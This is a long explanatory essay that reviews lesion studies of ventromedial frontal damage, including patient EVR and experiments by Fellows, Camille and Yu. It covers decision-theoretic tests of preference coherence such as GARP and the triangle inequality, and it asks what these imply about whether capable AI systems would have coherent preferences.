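# What ventromedial frontal damage shows about coherent preferences in people and AI

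## The brain region, the idea of coherent preference, and the argument that joins them

The ventromedial frontal lobe (VMF) is the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes, above the eye sockets and along the inner surfaces where the two hemispheres meet. People with VMF damage often seem to keep their intellectual abilities but choose less consistently than other people. One interpretation is that coherent preferences depend on a separate valuation system and do not automatically come with intelligence. If so, an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become very capable without acquiring coherent preferences.

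### Where the region lies

Researchers define the region's borders differently. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, include the orbitofrontal cortex, which is the underside of the frontal lobes, and the inner wall of each hemisphere below the genu (the front bend of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the hemispheres). Many papers study nearly the same area under the name ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of lesion studies, include only the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, along with the lower parts of the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. *Stability or Plasticity?*, a paper on social valuation, assigns the anterior cingulate areas to neighbouring regions. A result for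 "the vmPFC" in one paper may therefore not apply fully to the patients in another, though Messimeris and colleagues note that imaging and lesion studies have had little success distinguishing the parts.

The region's connections suggest what it does. According to Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, the orbitofrontal part receives taste, smell and visual input. It is connected to the amygdala and hypothalamus, which handle emotion and bodily needs, and sends a major output to the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's circuit for learning from reward. The region therefore receives information both about what a thing is and about whether the chooser wants it. Fellows compares it to an accountant who has joined an executive. Other frontal areas organize complex behaviour, while the VMF tracks what each option is worth to the chooser at that moment,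 relative to the other options. Neurologists have patients to study because ruptured aneurysms, head injuries and tumours commonly damage the area.

### Evidence from imaging and evidence from damage

An option's subjective value is what it is worth to the chooser. Much of the evidence that the vmPFC tracks subjective value comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. Activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum, a deeper structure that includes the nucleus accumbens, mostly rose with subjective value. This happened both when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome, for money as well as for primary rewards such as food. Activity in other areas, such as the anterior insula, rose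 with value in some studies and fell in others, perhaps because those areas respond to anything striking, good or bad.

The vmPFC pattern fits the idea of a common currency, in which the brain puts a snack, a song and a sum of money on one scale to compare them. But studies of "reward" also pick up the effects of pleasure and good news. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, raised this objection to the earlier pooling of studies and limited their own to 24 studies (731 people) that used a single kind of auction. A participant bids for an item, the computer draws a random price, and the participant buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to oneself. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum again rose with the bids, as did activity in the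 right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the right anterior insula.

In *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017) found that value-related activity in the central vmPFC overlaps considerably with the default mode network across 466 experiments. This network is a set of areas that grow more active when people have no outside task to do. Activity in the vmPFC alone therefore does not prove that someone is valuing anything.

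Scans also can't show that choice depends on the region. Activity there could track choice without being needed for it, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed but the car drives equally well without one. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness of imaging the "causality gap". Imaging finds regions that take part in a function, whereas damage can reveal which ones are essential. If an ability fails after damage to a region, the damage may be the cause. If the ability survives, the brain can manage without that region, at least once it has had time to adapt.

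Lesion studies have their own weaknesses. Joutsa and colleagues point out that amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the structure that textbooks link to memory, and that many deficits match a circuit better than a single region. A patient who chooses erratically may therefore have lost a centre for valuation or only one part of a larger circuit. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, add that natural damage tends to affect certain areas together, so the usual statistical methods can attribute a function to the wrong area. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) calls the method "quasi-experimental" because brain damage is not assigned at random, so patients may have differed from other people before the injury, for instance through small, unnoticed strokes.

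Despite these limits, damage is still the more direct test in humans of whether the VMF matters for choice. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) studied people with VMF damage in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* because recordings and scans could not show whether value signals are necessary for choices that maximize value. They found that people with this damage were more likely to violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a test of consistency that economists use. What such a violation means depends on how one defines a preference.

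### Preference, ranking and utility

An agent who prefers A to B considers A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to meet when comparing two investment portfolios, but harder when comparing teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

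If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, they put all the options in one ranking, with ties allowed. One can then number the options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. A rule that assigns such numbers is a utility function, and it exists only if the preferences meet both conditions. The numbers represent only the order of the options. If someone likes cocoa most, then coffee, then tea, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe their preferences as well as 300, 2 and 1 do. Preferences are coherent, in the basic sense, if they fit a single ranking of this kind.

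A stronger sense concerns gambles. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must count as 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The distances between the numbers now matter, as well as their order. An agent that ranks all gambles by such probability-weighted averages maximizes expected utility. An agent can rank options consistently and still fail this standard.

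A value signal in the brain might help make preferences transitive because numbers are transitive. If 7 is greater than 5 and 5 is greater than 3, then 7 is greater than 3. An agent that gives each option one number, whatever the alternatives, and always picks the option with the larger number will never choose in a circle unless the numbers change. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys and other non-human primates that encode an option's value in the same way regardless of what else is on offer. Electrical stimulation experiments have tied activity in this region to the animals' choices.

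An agent that compares options on a different feature each time has no such protection against choice cycles. A buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on looks may well choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Philosophers often object to cyclic preferences because they invite a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind.

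Observers can see choices, however, but have to infer preferences from them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, an approach known as revealed preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts. Completeness is then almost guaranteed, because a person who has to choose always picks something. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may have no such judgment about two options. This disagreement affects how to interpret a patient's choices. If a patient picks one painting on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the preference has reversed by Samuelson's definition. On the philosophers' view, the patient may have had the same faint leaning on both days, or none at all.

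### A violation of GARP, worked through

GARP tests whether a person's purchases are consistent with one ranking. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains it with apples and oranges. In a similar example with whole fruit, a person has 8 dollars to spend. Apples cost 1 dollar and oranges cost 2, and the person buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On another occasion, the prices are swapped, and the person, again with 8 dollars, buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

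| Bundle | Cost with apples at $1, oranges at $2 | Cost with apples at $2, oranges at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges | $8 (bought) | $7 |
| 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 | $8 (bought) |

Each purchase looks sensible, and yet no single ranking fits both if the person always likes more fruit better than less. On the first occasion the person could have had 3 apples and 2 oranges for 7 dollars and spent the last dollar on a fourth apple. The person bought 2 apples and 3 oranges instead, so that bundle must be at least as good as 4 apples and 2 oranges, which in turn is better than 3 apples and 2 oranges. On the second occasion the spare dollar would have bought a fourth orange, and the same reasoning runs the other way. Writing u(apples, oranges) for the utility of a bundle, the two purchases require

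u(2, 3) ≥ u(4, 2) > u(3, 2) ≥ u(2, 4) > u(2, 3).

The utility of 2 apples and 3 oranges would have to exceed itself, so no utility function that rises with quantity can fit these choices, whatever the person's taste in fruit. The proof depends on the spare dollar, because if both bundles had cost exactly 8 dollars on both occasions, the person might have been indifferent between them and picked at random.

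GARP extends this to chains of purchases. If a chain of choices shows that bundle X is at least as good as bundle Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when the person bought Y. Choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function if and only if they satisfy this condition. Economists measure how bad a violation is with Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means full consistency. In the fruit example, the index is 7/8, or 0.875, because the contradiction disappears if we assume the person wasted an eighth of each budget.

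GARP checks all the purchases against one unchanging utility function, so a person whose tastes changed between the two shopping trips could fail it while following a clear ranking on each. The patients' violations therefore don't necessarily mean that they chose without a ranking. The test also concerns only the pattern of choices. Katzen and colleagues, who adapted it for a worm with 302 neurons, stress that consistent choices neither require nor prove logical reasoning.

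### From patients to machines

If consistent choice and logical reasoning are separate ideas, a brain injury might impair one without the other. The best-known modern example is patient EVR, who after ventromedial frontal damage could deliberate for hours about where to dine. The argument from such patients to AI has five steps.

1. The patients' reasoning is intact.
2. Their choices are incoherent.
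3. So coherence is not a by-product of reasoning.
4. So coherence needs a dedicated valuation system, a part of the agent that computes how good options are for it and is separable from its general reasoning.
5. So a capable AI may lack coherent preferences unless it has such a system.

The argument draws on both neuroscience and AI. Camille and colleagues concluded from their GARP results that the VMF plays a critical role in value-maximizing choice. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019) likewise takes the patient findings to suggest that the region is "necessary for consistent behavior". The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has mentioned a patient of this sort when discussing value functions, which estimate how promising a learning system's situation is.

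Step 1 is a claim about test results and daily life, which the section "What the damage spares and what it disturbs" examines. "Reasoning" covers many abilities, and the argument depends on the patients having kept the ones a person would use to keep choices consistent. In step 2, the word "incoherent" is ambiguous. A patient's preferences might be circular, or they might form a proper ranking that changes from one choice to the next. Both can produce choice cycles and GARP violations. The section "Whether the patients' preferences are intransitive or only unstable" covers the experiments that can distinguish them.

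The section "What 'dedicated valuation system' can mean, and which meaning the evidence supports" discusses steps 3 and 4. Even if reasoning alone does not produce coherence, we need a further argument to show that one separable system does, because memory of past choices might contribute, or many regions might carry out valuation together.

Step 5 extends the conclusion from human brains to machines built and trained quite differently. "Whether inconsistent choosers can be exploited, and what that implies for capable agents" examines whether the threat of losses would push an agent towards coherence whatever its internal design. "Whether coherence grows with capability in AI models" tests steps 3 and 5 against the behaviour of AI models, and "What consistent answers from a language model do and do not show" covers how much that behaviour can prove. "Whether language models contain a valuation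 system" examines their internal workings, where the valuation system that step 5 requires would have to be.

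## What the damage spares and what it disturbs

### Patient EVR

EVR was 35 and a successful accountant when doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour that grows from the membranes around the brain, pressing on both of his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the underside of both frontal lobes and the lower part of their inner surfaces (Loring and Meador, 2006, *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*). He returned to work after three months, then quit to join a home-building partnership with a former co-worker whom the company had fired. His family and friends warned him against it. The business failed, and he lost all his savings and declared bankruptcy. Later employers dismissed him, mostly for being late and disorganized. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

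He also struggled with small decisions. Messimeris and colleagues quote the original case report, in which choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He went over each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drove to each to see how busy it was, and still could not choose. Before buying a minor item, he compared brands, prices and payment methods.

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published the case in 1985, nevertheless found that his measurable intelligence was superior. The rest of his neuropsychological examination, including memory, language and perception, was normal. His scores were so inconsistent with how he lived that people took him for a malingerer.

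In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how people ought to behave. They gave him hypothetical social problems and asked him to think of possible responses, foresee consequences, find the steps towards a social goal and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as the comparison subjects or better. Damasio later recalled in *Descartes' Error* that EVR, after listing plenty of options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

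That remark points to what such tests leave out. The examiner supplies the problem and decides when it is finished, and the person succeeds by listing good options, without having to pick one and live with it. The examiner also doesn't ask the same question a week later to see whether the answers agree, so a person with very unsteady preferences can still score well.

An ordinary IQ score is also weak evidence that someone's frontal lobes work normally. Loring and Meador describe K.M., a man who had severe epilepsy after a head injury. The surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes, and two months later K.M. scored 94 on an IQ test, up from 83. A change in test version may explain part of the rise, but his score had not collapsed. K.M.'s case differs from EVR's because the tissue Penfield removed was already diseased and K.M. behaved better without it.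 Still, a score that holds up after the loss of so much frontal tissue can't be a sensitive measure of what that tissue does.

Step 1 of the argument, that the patients' reasoning is intact, holds for EVR's test scores but is doubtful as a general description. Researchers who have studied these patients in groups report a wider range of problems. Besides poor decisions about value, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list deficits in empathy, moral judgment, recognizing emotions, and thinking about the future and about what might have been. People might use these last two abilities to keep their choices consistent with one another. Some patients also confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Fellows writes only that patients often do "relatively well" on traditional tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour.

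EVR's case gives little support to step 2, that the patients' choices are incoherent. A choice cycle requires three conflicting choices, and at the restaurants he often made none. If he couldn't rank the restaurants, his preferences were incomplete, which is different from being intransitive. He may also have had a ranking but been unable to stop checking it. The partnership was a terrible investment, but a person can make one while following consistent priorities.

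Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, is a closer match. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote twenty years later that Gage made many plans but dropped each one, as soon as it was arranged, for another that seemed more feasible. Gage's preferences seem to have kept changing, but we can't tell from Harlow's description whether he had a clear ranking each time he changed his mind.

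Damasio explained cases like EVR's with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the brain partly revives the bodily feeling that went with similar outcomes in the past, such as a tightening of the stomach. The feeling marks the option as promising or dangerous before the person has finished reasoning, which leaves fewer options to think about. On this account, the VMF links situations to such feelings, and a person without the link has to weigh every restaurant on every count. The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which healthy players learn to avoid decks of cards with big wins and even bigger losses, while patients with VMF damage keep choosing them. But Fellows points out that the bad decks start with the highest rewards, so players have to reverse an early preference. When researchers removed that feature, the patients did as well as healthy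 people. The patients may have trouble changing their choices when rewards change, whether or not they lack a warning feeling.

### Choosing between two colours

Gambles and investments mix valuation with risk, delay and learning, so in 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested valuation more directly, using choices that involved none of these. They showed 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy controls pairs of foods, colours or famous people and asked which they preferred in each pair. The choices were hypothetical. If a person needs the VMF to compare values, damage to it should disturb even a choice between two colours.

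Patients whose damage included the VMF violated transitivity more often than controls did. Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not have this effect. Yu and colleagues found inconsistent choices at a rate of 9.93 percent after VMF damage and 5.71 percent in healthy people, which they describe as roughly similar to the rates in the earlier pairwise studies. Fellows and Farah also tested perceptual judgments, but these did not match the preference judgments well in difficulty, so a patient with general difficulty making comparisons might have managed the easy ones and failed the hard ones.

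### Juice boxes and chocolate bars

Camille and colleagues used real food and the GARP test. *Researchers determine region of the brain necessary for making decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2011), a press release on the experiment, describes the procedure. Each participant picked a favourite kind of juice and of chocolate, then received 11 sheets of paper, one at a time. Each sheet listed two or more bundles, and the participant chose the one they liked best. At the end they received one of their 11 chosen bundles, which gave them a reason to choose honestly.

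The bundles on each sheet implied prices, though none were listed. One sheet offered 6 juices and 2 chocolates, 3 juices and 3 chocolates, or no juice and 4 chocolates. Each extra chocolate meant giving up 3 juices, so chocolate cost three times as much as juice. If a juice cost 1 unit, each bundle cost 12. The relative prices and the budget changed from sheet to sheet, so choices on different sheets could contradict each other.

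In the release's example, someone takes 2 chocolates over 6 juices and later takes 2 juices over 6 chocolates. As with the apples and oranges, no single ranking fits both choices. Someone who prefers chocolate should have taken the 6 chocolates in the second choice, and someone who prefers juice should have taken the 6 juices in the first.

Most of the healthy controls made no inconsistent choices on the 11 sheets, whereas all but one of the people with VMF damage made at least one, and many made several. This difference looks larger than the one in the pairwise studies, partly because a patient who contradicts himself once in 11 choices is counted as inconsistent, just like one who does so constantly.

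Participants could review and change their earlier selections, which makes forgetfulness a less likely explanation for inconsistent choices. Joseph Kable, one of the researchers, said the team wanted to give people the best chance to be consistent without making it obvious how. Difficulty comparing quantities could still explain the inconsistency, because the sheets tested only preferences. Someone who misjudges whether 3 juices and 3 chocolates is more food than another bundle will also make contradictory choices.

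### Preference compared with perception

The most detailed of the three studies is *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012). It compared 15 people with VMF damage, 8 people with frontal damage that spared the VMF, and 23 healthy people of similar age and education. Participants saw 12 fruits in every possible pair, which makes 66 choices, and did the same for vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies, for a total of 330 preference choices each. The researchers avoided items such as politicians, about whom people already have firm opinions.

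To count errors, the researchers ranked the 12 items by how often the participant had chosen each one. Choosing a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one counted as an error. Suppose a person compares four fruits, choosing apple over banana and cherry, banana over cherry and fig, cherry over fig, and fig over apple. Apple and banana have two wins each, and cherry and fig have one each, so choosing fig over apple counts as one error.

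The method is lenient in counting errors. If someone chooses apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, each fruit wins once, so all three tie and no error is counted. In an otherwise orderly set of choices, one reversed choice counts as an error only if the two items were at least three places apart in the ranking. The researchers wanted this leniency because people naturally waver between things they like about equally. When they broke the ties, the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

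The patients with VMF damage made significantly more errors than the healthy group. Their difference from the other frontal patients was borderline significant (P = 0.05), even with one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. The frontal patients without VMF damage did not differ significantly from healthy people. The VMF group showed a similar pattern in all five categories, with the largest differences from healthy people for vegetables and puppies. Healthy people had the most trouble with colours.

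The 15 patients averaged about 29 errors in 330 choices, or 9 percent. The five with damage on both sides of the brain averaged 40 errors, the five with damage only on the left averaged 23.8, and the five with damage only on the right averaged 24.4. One patient made 59 errors, or 18 percent.

A person who tossed a coin for each pair would make errors in about 25 percent of choices, not 50, because the ranking is built from the same choices it is used to judge. (A choice counts as an error only if the chosen item won at least two fewer of its other ten pairings than the rejected item did. With coin tosses, this is as likely as getting no more than 8 heads in 20 tosses, a probability of 0.25.) The patients' error rate of 9 percent was much closer to the 5.71 percent that Yu and colleagues later found in healthy people, using the same kind of scoring, than to the rate for coin tosses.

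Henri-Bhargava and colleagues also gave three perceptual tasks in the same format. Participants judged which of two men looked older, which of two lines was longer, and which of two patches was closer to pure blue. The groups did not differ significantly, although the VMF patients again made the most errors. To check whether the VMF patients had particular trouble with preferences, the researchers subtracted each person's average errors per perceptual task from their average per preference task. The gap differed significantly among the groups, at 3 errors for the VMF group, 1.5 for the other frontal patients and 1.1 for healthy people.

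This is good but not conclusive evidence that the damage affects preference more than perception. Every group found the preference tasks harder, so if the VMF patients had a mild problem with all comparisons, it might have shown up more clearly on those tasks even without any special problem with value.

### How well the patients reasoned

The same study includes scores on general mental tests, which provide a check on step 1. The table gives each group's average. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment is a short screening test of memory, attention, language and other abilities. In a backward digit span test, people repeat a list of numbers in reverse order.

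| Measure | VMF damage (15 people) | Other frontal damage (8 people) | Healthy (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated IQ | 114 | 117 | 122 |
| Montreal Cognitive Assessment (out of 30) | 25.8 | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| Backward digit span | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Words listed for three given letters | 32 | 27 | 43 |
| Extra errors on preference compared with perception | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The VMF patients had above-average estimated IQs, as EVR did. But they scored significantly below the healthy group on the screening test, the digit span and the word lists. Part of the gap on the screening test arose because the researchers turned away healthy volunteers who scored 26 or lower, a rule that would have excluded the average patient. The digit span result is harder to dismiss, because comparing two options requires holding both in working memory.

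The patients with other frontal damage therefore matter more to the argument than the healthy people do. Their general scores did not differ significantly from those of the VMF patients, yet they chose more consistently. This supports a weaker version of step 1, that the VMF patients reason no worse than some other people who choose normally. Even that version depends on a comparison group of eight patients. In the later experiment by Yu and colleagues, people with frontal damage outside the VMF made inconsistent choices 9.09 percent of the time, almost as often as the VMF patients did.

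Poor memory could also make preferences look unstable, if people stay consistent by remembering what they picked before. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues found no sign of this. Some of the participants took a difficult test of memory for faces, and the other frontal patients scored somewhat lower than the VMF patients but had steadier preferences. Participants with lower memory scores did not tend to make more preference errors.

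The researchers asked participants to choose quickly and to treat each pair in isolation, and never mentioned consistency, so the experiment measured how consistent people are when they aren't trying to be. A patient with good reasoning might well do better if someone explained transitivity and asked for consistent answers. None of the three studies tested this, so they don't show whether deliberate reasoning could make up for the damage.

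### Normal speed, unusual choices

EVR took hours to choose a restaurant, but the VMF patients in the 2012 experiment chose about as fast as everyone else. Like healthy people, they took longer when two items were closer together in their own ranking.

Henri-Bhargava and colleagues used these times to compare three explanations of the errors. The first was that the damage makes all the options seem about equally good, so people choose almost at random. Patients would then have been unusually slow or fast overall, or taken about as long over distant pairs as over close ones. The second was that the damage makes people act before they have finished comparing, which would have made their choices unusually quick. Neither pattern appeared consistently. The third explanation, which fitted best, was that each option has a distinct value at the moment of choice and patients compare these values well,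 but the values shift from one trial to the next.

A normal reaction time is indirect evidence that the patients' values shift, since the participants saw each pair only once. A researcher would have to ask about the same two items repeatedly to find out whether a preference really changes. The hypothesis still makes it harder to treat EVR as the typical case, because he had difficulty choosing, while these patients chose promptly and then contradicted their choices.

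### Judgments of value that survive the damage

The patients can often say how much they like something even when their choices don't reflect it. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* reports a test in which people with vmPFC damage learned which actions earned which foods, then ate one food until they'd had enough. Their ratings of its pleasantness were normal, but they kept choosing the action that produced it. They had learned the connection between action and food as well as anyone, but failed to use the food's new value to guide their choice.

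Such a failure differs from a choice cycle. If someone is tired of crisps but keeps ordering them, the preference shown by how they rate the food conflicts with the preference shown by what they pick. Their orders may still be consistent with each other, in which case they would pass a test like GARP, which uses only choices.

Other findings also suggest that the damage preserves much of the experience of value. Messimeris and colleagues cite a gambling experiment in which patients rated winning money as pleasant and showed the usual bodily responses to it. A large study of combat veterans with penetrating brain injuries found no increase in anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, after damage to both sides of the vmPFC, although another study found lower self-reported happiness. Patients can generally learn which of several things brings a reward if the rule is simple and fixed. They have more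 trouble with reversal learning, in which the reward switches from one choice to another.

Poor reversal learning and inconsistent preference may be separate problems, though the 2012 experiment can't settle this because only eight of its VMF patients had also taken a reversal test. Among those eight, patients who made more preference errors tended to do worse on reversal, but the relationship was weak, and the patient with 59 preference errors was close to the healthy average on reversal.

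Some influences on choice also don't depend on the VMF. People tend to pick whatever they look at longer, even if they rated it lower beforehand. Vaidya and Fellows (2015), in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, examined this bias in 33 people with frontal damage and 27 healthy people. VMF damage did not change the bias, but damage higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes made it stronger.

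Results for more complicated decisions vary between studies. Some find that patients take more risks or give up more money to be paid sooner, and others find no difference. Patients sometimes do better than healthy people. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with medial prefrontal damage on one side and one with vmPFC damage on both. Participants picked the more likely winner and then bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, and the patients showed less of this bias.

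### Weaknesses of the group studies

The three studies of simple preferences are not fully independent, because some patients took part in more than one. Of the 15 VMF patients in the 2012 study, seven had also taken part in the experiment with juice and chocolate, and three had taken part in the 2007 study. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues repeated their analysis without those three and got the same pattern, so the 2012 result confirms the one from 2007. They say it should not count as an independent confirmation of the result with juice and chocolate.

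The groups are also small. Messimeris and colleagues note that studies of vmPFC damage typically include about ten patients or fewer, most with damage on only one side. EVR had damage on both sides. In the 2012 study, patients with damage on both sides made about two-thirds more errors than the others, but with five people in each subgroup the difference was far from statistically significant. If the healthy side can partly compensate, studies of mostly one-sided damage will underestimate what the region does.

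In some patients in the VMF group, the damage extended upwards or forwards into neighbouring areas. Including patients with damage to those areas but not to the VMF helps to separate the effects, if that group is large enough. Patients with similar scans may also have lost different amounts of function because their damage had different causes. A tumour like EVR's grows slowly, so the brain may have time to reorganize around it, whereas a stroke or a burst aneurysm destroys tissue suddenly.

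Messimeris and colleagues call the effects on choice consistency small where they appear at all, and note that the patients can still make decisions readily. It is hard to see how a rise from about 6 to about 10 inconsistent choices in a hundred could by itself have made someone lose his savings, his job and two marriages. Small fluctuations might do more harm when a decision has many parts, but these experiments did not test that. According to Fellows, reversal learning is the laboratory measure that does track how badly patients manage in everyday life.

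## Whether the patients' preferences are intransitive or only unstable

In the earlier studies of simple preferences, patients saw each pair of items only once, so a circular set of choices could come from either intransitive or unstable preferences. Suppose a patient chose an apple over a banana, the banana over a cherry, and the cherry over the apple. The patient might really prefer the fruits in a circle, and would then give the same three answers tomorrow. Or the patient might have had a consistent ranking at each question, but the ranking had changed by the third. Asked again, this patient might well choose the apple over the cherry.

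Counting the cycles in a patient's choices doesn't show whether the preferences are intransitive or only unstable, because the count depends on which choice was reversed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with shapes numbered from 0 to 101. Someone prefers higher numbers to lower ones, with a single exception. If the exception is choosing 0 over 2, the choices contain one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If it is choosing 0 over 101, they contain 100 cycles, because every number in between completes one. Either way, the person is one reversed choice away from a perfect ranking. To tell intransitive preferences from unstable ones, a researcher has to repeat the questions and see how often each answer comes up.

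### Rankings that change

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who lets his adviser pick where they meet. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The student suspects that she is irrational, but she always picks the place closest to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday.

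Her choices fit a mixture model, in which every choice follows some transitive ranking but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. The probability that she chooses A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. The model allows any mixture, from a single fixed ranking to all possible rankings being equally likely.

Such a flexible model might seem able to explain anything, but it isn't. Take the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". At most two of them can be true in any one ranking, so the three rates can add up to at most 2 in any mixture of rankings. If the person always has to choose, the rate of C over A is 1 minus the rate of A over C, and the limit becomes

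P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Under the triangle inequality, the rate of choosing A over C can be no higher than the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C. This has to hold for every three options, in every order. With five options or fewer, any set of rates that satisfies it in every case fits some mixture of rankings.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side of the inequality |
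|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a cycle nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 (fails) |
| Tosses a coin every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (passes) |
| Rotates among ABC, BCA and CAB | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 (just passes) |

The coin-tosser passes because coin tosses look the same as an equal mixture of all six rankings. The adviser, in the third row, makes majority choices that form a cycle, although she never has a circular preference. Similarly, in an election, three voters who each hold one of her rankings produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

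An older test, weak stochastic transitivity, is based only on majorities. It requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time. The adviser fails this test, so failing it doesn't prove that someone has circular preferences. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses rates of 0.6 and 0.8 as an example. The person must then choose A over C at least 50 percent of the time under the weak condition and at least 80 percent under the strong one.

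With those rates, the triangle inequality requires only 40 percent, but it becomes stricter than the weak condition when preferences are firm. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second adviser who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time and A over C 70 percent of the time. He meets the weak condition, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce his choices. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which applies both the weak condition and the triangle inequality to AI models, notes that neither implies the other. Anyone who meets the strong condition also meets the triangle inequality.

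### Fifteen rounds of the same choices

Yu and colleagues gave this test to 13 people with VMF damage, 10 people with frontal damage that spared the VMF, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Participants chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. Each category had five items, making 10 pairs, and each pair came up 15 times. Nearly everyone did the experiment in two sessions on different days.

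The researchers chose items that people like about equally, because preferences are least stable when the options are close in value. *The Role Of The Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex In Value-Based Decision-Making* (Yu, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, lists the items. The artworks were five paintings by Monet. The gambles all had an expected value of $8.80, with chances of winning from 28 to 44 percent, so a better chance meant a smaller prize.

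These gambles are an updated version of a set that the psychologist Amos Tversky used in 1969 to draw out intransitive choices. Some people take the bigger prize when the chances of winning are nearly the same, and the better chance otherwise. Someone who follows this rule picks 40 percent over 44, 36 over 40, 32 over 36 and 28 over 32, each time for a few dollars more. But the difference between 28 and 44 percent is too big to ignore, so they pick 44, which completes a cycle.

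Yu simulated several kinds of chooser to see how often they would pass. A person following Tversky's rule would never pass. A person who always gives the same answer for each pair, but whose answers for different pairs are unrelated, would pass about 12 percent of the time, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten two-option questions fit a ranking. This second chooser resembles a patient who has learned a separate habit for each pair and has no underlying values, and would pass in all three categories only about once in 600 tries.

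None of the 13 patients with VMF damage significantly violated the mixture model in any of the three categories (39 tests). In 34 tests, the patient's rates met the triangle inequalities. In the other five, they exceeded the limit by amounts that chance could explain, although one result was borderline (P = 0.05). All six significant violations in the experiment came from other participants: five healthy people and one patient with other frontal damage. Five of the six involved gambles. Yu's thesis identifies one healthy participant who followed Tversky's rule exactly, which confirms that the test can detect a real cycle.

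### Coin-tossing as an explanation

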